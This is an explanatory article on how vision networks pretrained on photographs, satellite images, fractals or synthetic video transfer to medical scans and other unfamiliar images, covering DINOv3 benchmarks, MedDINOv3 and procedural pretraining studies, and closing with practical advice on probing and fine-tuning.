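DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled natural images, partly by matching different crops of the same picture. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (September 2025, revised January 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested how well its features transfer to medical images. They froze three sizes of the model, S, B and L, and trained only a linear layer or a light head for each task. They copied greyscale images into all three colour channels and fed in three-dimensional scans one slice at a time.

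The table compares the best DINOv3 score with the best score from a medical model or method. Dice measures how well a predicted outline matches the true one. It is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Variation of information measures how much the predicted division of an image into cells differs from the true one, and is zero for a perfect match.

| Images and task | Measure | DINOv3 | Medical comparison | Best DINOv3 size |
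|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 conditions | AUC | 78.7% | 77.7% | L |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUC | 87.1% | 88.3% | L |
| CT scans, 18 abnormalities | AUC | 79.8% | 73.1% | B |
| Lymph node slides, cancer | AUC | 84.0% | 96.5% | S |
| Electron microscopy, outlining neurons | Variation of information (lower is better) | 1.78 | 0.57 | L |
| Whole-body PET and CT, outlining tumours | Dice | 14.5% | 62.5% | B |
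| Head and neck PET and CT, outlining tumours | Dice | 40.1% | 55.9% | S |

DINOv3 did well on X-rays and CT scans, although neither looks much like an ordinary photograph. Comparing it with a medical model on CT scans is slightly unfair to the medical model, which was trained on only about 50,000 scans.

The clearest failure was on the lymph node slides, where DINOv3 did no better than a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which scored 84.2%. The two tests differed only in the network that supplied the features, and DINOv3 had been trained on more than a thousand times as many images.

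The results for electron microscopy and PET are harder to interpret, because they compare a frozen network with methods designed and trained for the task. Both tasks also require outlining, which frozen DINOv3 did poorly even on more familiar scans. On ten tasks of outlining organs and tumours in CT and MRI scans, the B model's individual Dice scores average about 74% (the paper gives the average as 71.3%), while nnU-Net, a standard method for such tasks, averaged 81.4%. The evidence for transfer to CT is therefore stronger for recognising abnormalities than for outlining them.

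Liu and colleagues describe DINOv3's errors on electron microscopy as an order of magnitude worse than those of the specialised methods. Measured by variation of information, this is about right for the smallest DINOv3 model, but the largest was only three to five times worse than the best specialised method.

One suggested explanation is that DINOv3 mainly learned shapes and structures from photographs of objects. This would help with X-rays and CT, where disease often changes visible anatomy, but less with pathology slides and electron microscopy, which depend more on fine texture, or with PET, which shows metabolic activity instead of structure. The explanation is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test it directly. On PET and CT, the head may also have contributed to the failure. With CT slices alone, Dice was zero on both tumour collections, and in two runs the head marked no tumour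 anywhere.

A medical image's similarity to photographs doesn't predict well how DINOv3 will perform on it. Capsule endoscopy takes colour pictures with a tiny camera that the patient swallows, yet DINOv3 classified at most 77.7% of the frames correctly, compared with 99.3% for the best specialised method. But on video frames from robotic surgery, it separated instruments from the background better than the other methods.

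Larger models didn't reliably do better either. Size clearly helped on electron microscopy, where variation of information fell from 3.94 for the S model to 1.78 for the L model, but on the lymph node slides the S model scored 84.0% and the B model 80.5%. Higher resolution helped only up to a point on the X-rays with 14 conditions, where AUC peaked at 512 pixels a side and then fell.

### Continuing the training on CT scans

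The benchmark kept DINOv3 frozen throughout. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedDINOv3*, instead adapted all its weights to outline 15 abdominal organs in CT and MRI scans. They added one change at a time:

1. Starting from random weights gave a Dice score of 78.4%.
2. Starting from DINOv3's weights raised it to 81.4%.
3. Passing features from several layers to the part that draws the outlines, instead of from the last layer only, raised it to 83.5%.
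4. Using larger input images raised it to 85.5%.
5. Continuing DINOv3's label-free training on 3.87 million CT slices, before fine-tuning, raised it to 87.4%.

Pretraining on photographs added 3.0 points, the changes to architecture and resolution added 4.2, and extra pretraining on CT slices added 1.9. The order of the steps may affect these shares, but the network passed nnU-Net's 84.8% before any extra pretraining on CT. A different design, which kept DINOv3 frozen, scored 80.9%, but it differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of fine-tuning alone.

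The final network also outscored nnU-Net by 5.5 points on a second set of abdominal organs. On liver tumours the two were nearly equal, at 75.3% and 75.0%. All these scores come from a single split into training and test scans. The 16 collections that supplied the CT slices also included the four used for testing. If those slices included slices from the test scans, the network had already trained on them without labels, which could make the benefit of CT training look larger than it would be at a new hospital.

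### Rivers, roads and blood vessels

In *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (August 2026), Budimir, Gong and colleagues asked whether a network trained on another kind of non-medical image would suit eye scans better than one trained on photographs. They compared the natural-image DINOv3 with a version of the same size trained on 493 million satellite images, in which rivers and roads form thin, branching lines much as blood vessels do. Both networks stayed frozen.

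The satellite version did better on most tasks, although it was trained on less than a third as many images. Its Dice score was 42.5% against 37.3% for outlining bleeding in wide-angle retina images, and 60.2% against 56.1% for outlining capillaries. The two versions did equally well at outlining vessels in one set of retinal photographs. The satellite version also outlined signs of diabetic eye disease better than two networks trained on retinal images, scoring 48.0% overall against 43.2% for the better of the two.

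It did worst on grading swelling in OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. It got 83.9% right, compared with 86.2% for the natural-image version and 88.9% for a network trained on OCT scans. But it outlined all eight retinal layers in OCT scans better than the natural-image version did, so which pretraining is best depends on more than the type of scan.

Budimir and colleagues conclude that how well the pretraining images match the task may matter more than how many there are. The images have to match in the right respect, since a network trained on retinal images can still perform worse than one trained on images of rivers. They suggest that one of the retinal networks did badly partly because its training left out DINOv3's final high-resolution stage. Fine-tuning, which they didn't test, might narrow all these differences.

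### Fractals as training images

The reverse test pretrains a network on images that contain no real objects. *How to Sample High Quality 3D Fractals for Action Recognition Pre-Training?* (2026), which extends the method to video, traces it to FractalDB, a collection of fractals that Kataoka and colleagues introduced in 2020. To draw a fractal, a program starts at one point and repeatedly applies a randomly chosen rule of the form

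x → Ax + b

where A is a two-by-two matrix that stretches, turns or slants the plane, and b is a shift. The points it visits build up the shape. The numbers in the rules also define the classes, so nobody has to label the images.

*Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) credits FractalDB with beating ImageNet pretraining in some fine-tuned comparisons. In *FDSML*, Otake, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) show how much this depends on the network and the task. They also developed a method in which the network learns from comparisons instead of classes. Given three fractals, it learns which of two has rules more like those of the third. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, which for products is how often the closest match in a collection of photographs shows the same product.

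| Network and task | No pretraining | FractalDB | Best new fractal version | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Small transformer, flowers | 48.7% | 74.0% | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.5% | 70.4% | 72.7% | – |
| ResNet-50, products | 70.4% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 79.1% |

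Pretraining the small transformer on fractals worked as well as pretraining it on photographs for CIFAR-10, but much worse for flowers. ResNet-50 was worse at classifying ImageNet photographs after pretraining on fractals than with no pretraining.

Transformers may gain so much because they have less built into them. A convolutional network is designed to look for the same local patterns all over an image, while a transformer has to learn much of this from data. That data may not need to be visual. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, a 2025 paper, briefly trained vision transformers on non-visual data from simple programs before the usual training on photographs. This procedural warm-up raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average and worked better than the same number of fractals. As with the rescaled weights in *Transfusion*, part of what pretraining provides seems to be a better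 starting point for learning that has little to do with the content of the images.

### Choosing useful noise

Some synthetic images train networks better than others. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) trained networks on structured noise designed to share known statistics of natural images, and the networks learned useful visual features. In *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026), Choi, Torralba and colleagues tried to predict which synthetic collections work best. They used the probability model of Guth and colleagues, which gives plain scenes a high probability and dense textures a low one. Photographs cover a wide range of these probabilities, and Choi and colleagues measured how closely each synthetic collection matched that range.

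One study pretrained the same transformer separately on each of nine image collections and tested it on ImageNet photographs. Random noise gave 20.3% accuracy with a linear probe and 52.3% after fine-tuning. Fractals gave 23.9% and 56.7%, and images from a diffusion model, which matched the photographs most closely, gave 29.2% and 59.6%. Across the collections, the rank correlation between mismatch with the photographs and probe accuracy was −0.87.

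Something other than matching the range of probabilities may make a collection useful, though. Most of the closely matching collections came from generators trained on photographs, so their images, unlike fractals and simple noise, resemble photographs in many other ways.

### Moving shapes instead of real videos

Synthetic video gives the clearest contrast between frozen and fine-tuned networks. In *Learning Video Representations without Natural Videos*, Yu, Chen and Gandelsman (2024) pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden parts of artificial clips, then tested it on UCF101, which contains real videos of 101 human actions. They began with clips of still circles and added one property in each new set. The second-to-last set used textures from an untrained image generator, and the last used crops of ImageNet photographs.

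| Pretraining videos | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 51.4% |
| Still circles | 13.2% | 67.8% |
| Moving circles | 15.5% | 85.2% |
| Accelerating, changing shapes | 18.9% | 88.1% |
| The same with synthetic textures | 25.2% | 90.2% |
| The same with crops of photographs | 24.8% | 91.3% |
| Real UCF101 videos | 48.0% | 91.3% |

With a linear probe, the version with photograph crops closed only 40.6% of the gap between no pretraining and pretraining on real videos, and the fully synthetic version closed about 42%. After fine-tuning, the fully synthetic version closed 97.2% of the gap and the version with photograph crops closed all of it.

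Making the circles move raised fine-tuned accuracy by 17 points but probe accuracy by only two. Pretraining on moving circles evidently helped the network learn to recognize actions during fine-tuning, but didn't give it features that already distinguished them. Yu and colleagues suspect that low-level differences between real and synthetic clips make the frozen features less effective, and that fine-tuning corrects for these differences.

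Earlier work on still images found a weaker form of the same pattern. Yu and colleagues report that pretraining on the best synthetic images from the 2021 noise study closed 86.5% of the gap to real-image pretraining after fine-tuning, and 56.5% with a linear probe.

The real-video baseline was fairly weak because UCF101 has only about 9,500 training videos. On Kinetics-400, which is 20 times larger, the version with photograph crops still closed about 87% of the gap after fine-tuning. On damaged video, this version beat pretraining on real videos for 11 of 14 types of damage, compared with only six for the fully synthetic version.

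### Why edges carry over when classes don't

A filter in the first layer of a network covers only a small patch of the image, often 7 by 7 pixels. At that size, the edges of a rib in an X-ray, a leaf in a photograph and a branch of a fractal can look nearly the same, because each is a light area next to a dark one. A Gabor filter responds to all three. A whole scan may therefore be very different from any photograph even though most of its small patches resemble patches of photographs.

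Natural images also share a typical spectrum, which describes how strongly brightness varies at each level of detail. The strength at spatial frequency s, the number of light–dark cycles across a given distance, is roughly

A / s^α

where A sets the overall strength and α is usually between 0.5 and 2. With α = 1.3, a pattern twice as fine is about 2.5 times weaker. In static, α is zero, so all levels of detail are equally strong. Yu and colleagues found that the synthetic videos that worked best had values of α between 1.2 and 1.4. A network that has learned to handle such a mix of coarse and fine detail can use much of that skill on other images with a similar mix.

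The combinations of edges and textures that distinguish classes differ from one kind of image to another. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) trained networks only on abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs. They then froze the networks and classified each photograph by finding labelled photographs with similar features. The best of these networks classified 37.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 1.8% for an untrained network and 47.3% for one trained on photographs of places.

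The networks separated a bicycle from its background well, but gave the hub and spokes of its wheel very different features. A network trained on real photographs gave the hub and spokes similar features, because they appeared together many times in its training images. Treating parts of an object separately can lead to a wrong match, such as a picture of a different object with similar metal parts.

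Knowledge of real objects doesn't always help. The network trained on the same abstract patterns classified flowers with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the network trained on places. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the places network had devoted capacity to associations that don't help tell flowers apart. Their networks also matched or beat the best results published with a set of medical collections on seven of the ten they studied. They used medical images only as labelled examples for comparison.

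Low-level features aren't universal either. When Raghu and colleagues took a small network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on retina images, the fine-tuning erased some of the Gabor filters it had learned. DINOv3's failures on pathology slides suggest that a network can handle edges well and still lack the finer distinctions a task needs.

These results support a weaker version of the claim that pretrained networks fail on unnatural images because training didn't cover them. Missing training data does limit frozen features, but pretrained weights can be a useful starting point for fine-tuning even on kinds of images that were absent from pretraining. Resemblance to photographs also matters less than whether the pretraining images led the network to learn the distinctions that the new task requires.

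### Adapting a network to unfamiliar images

Fine-tuning is usually a better default than frozen features when there are at least a few thousand labelled images. A linear probe is still worth running first because it takes little compute and is sometimes good enough, as it was for chest X-rays. If the probe scores poorly, fine-tuning is worth trying before giving up on the network.

Weights pretrained on photographs are a sensible starting point for most scans, particularly when labels are scarce. With hundreds of thousands of labelled images, a much smaller network trained from scratch may do about as well and use less compute to run. A larger pretrained model needs testing on the actual task, since neither larger models nor higher resolution reliably improved DINOv3's results.

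Continuing the pretraining on unlabelled scans can help if many are available. In MedDINOv3, however, using several layers and larger images helped more, and these changes are simpler to try. For scans full of vessels or other thin lines, pretraining on satellite images is also worth comparing.

Synthetic pretraining is most useful when privacy or licensing rules out real images and there are enough labels to fine-tune afterwards. It should always be compared with training the same network from random weights, because pretraining on FractalDB made ResNet-50 worse on both ImageNet and product matching.
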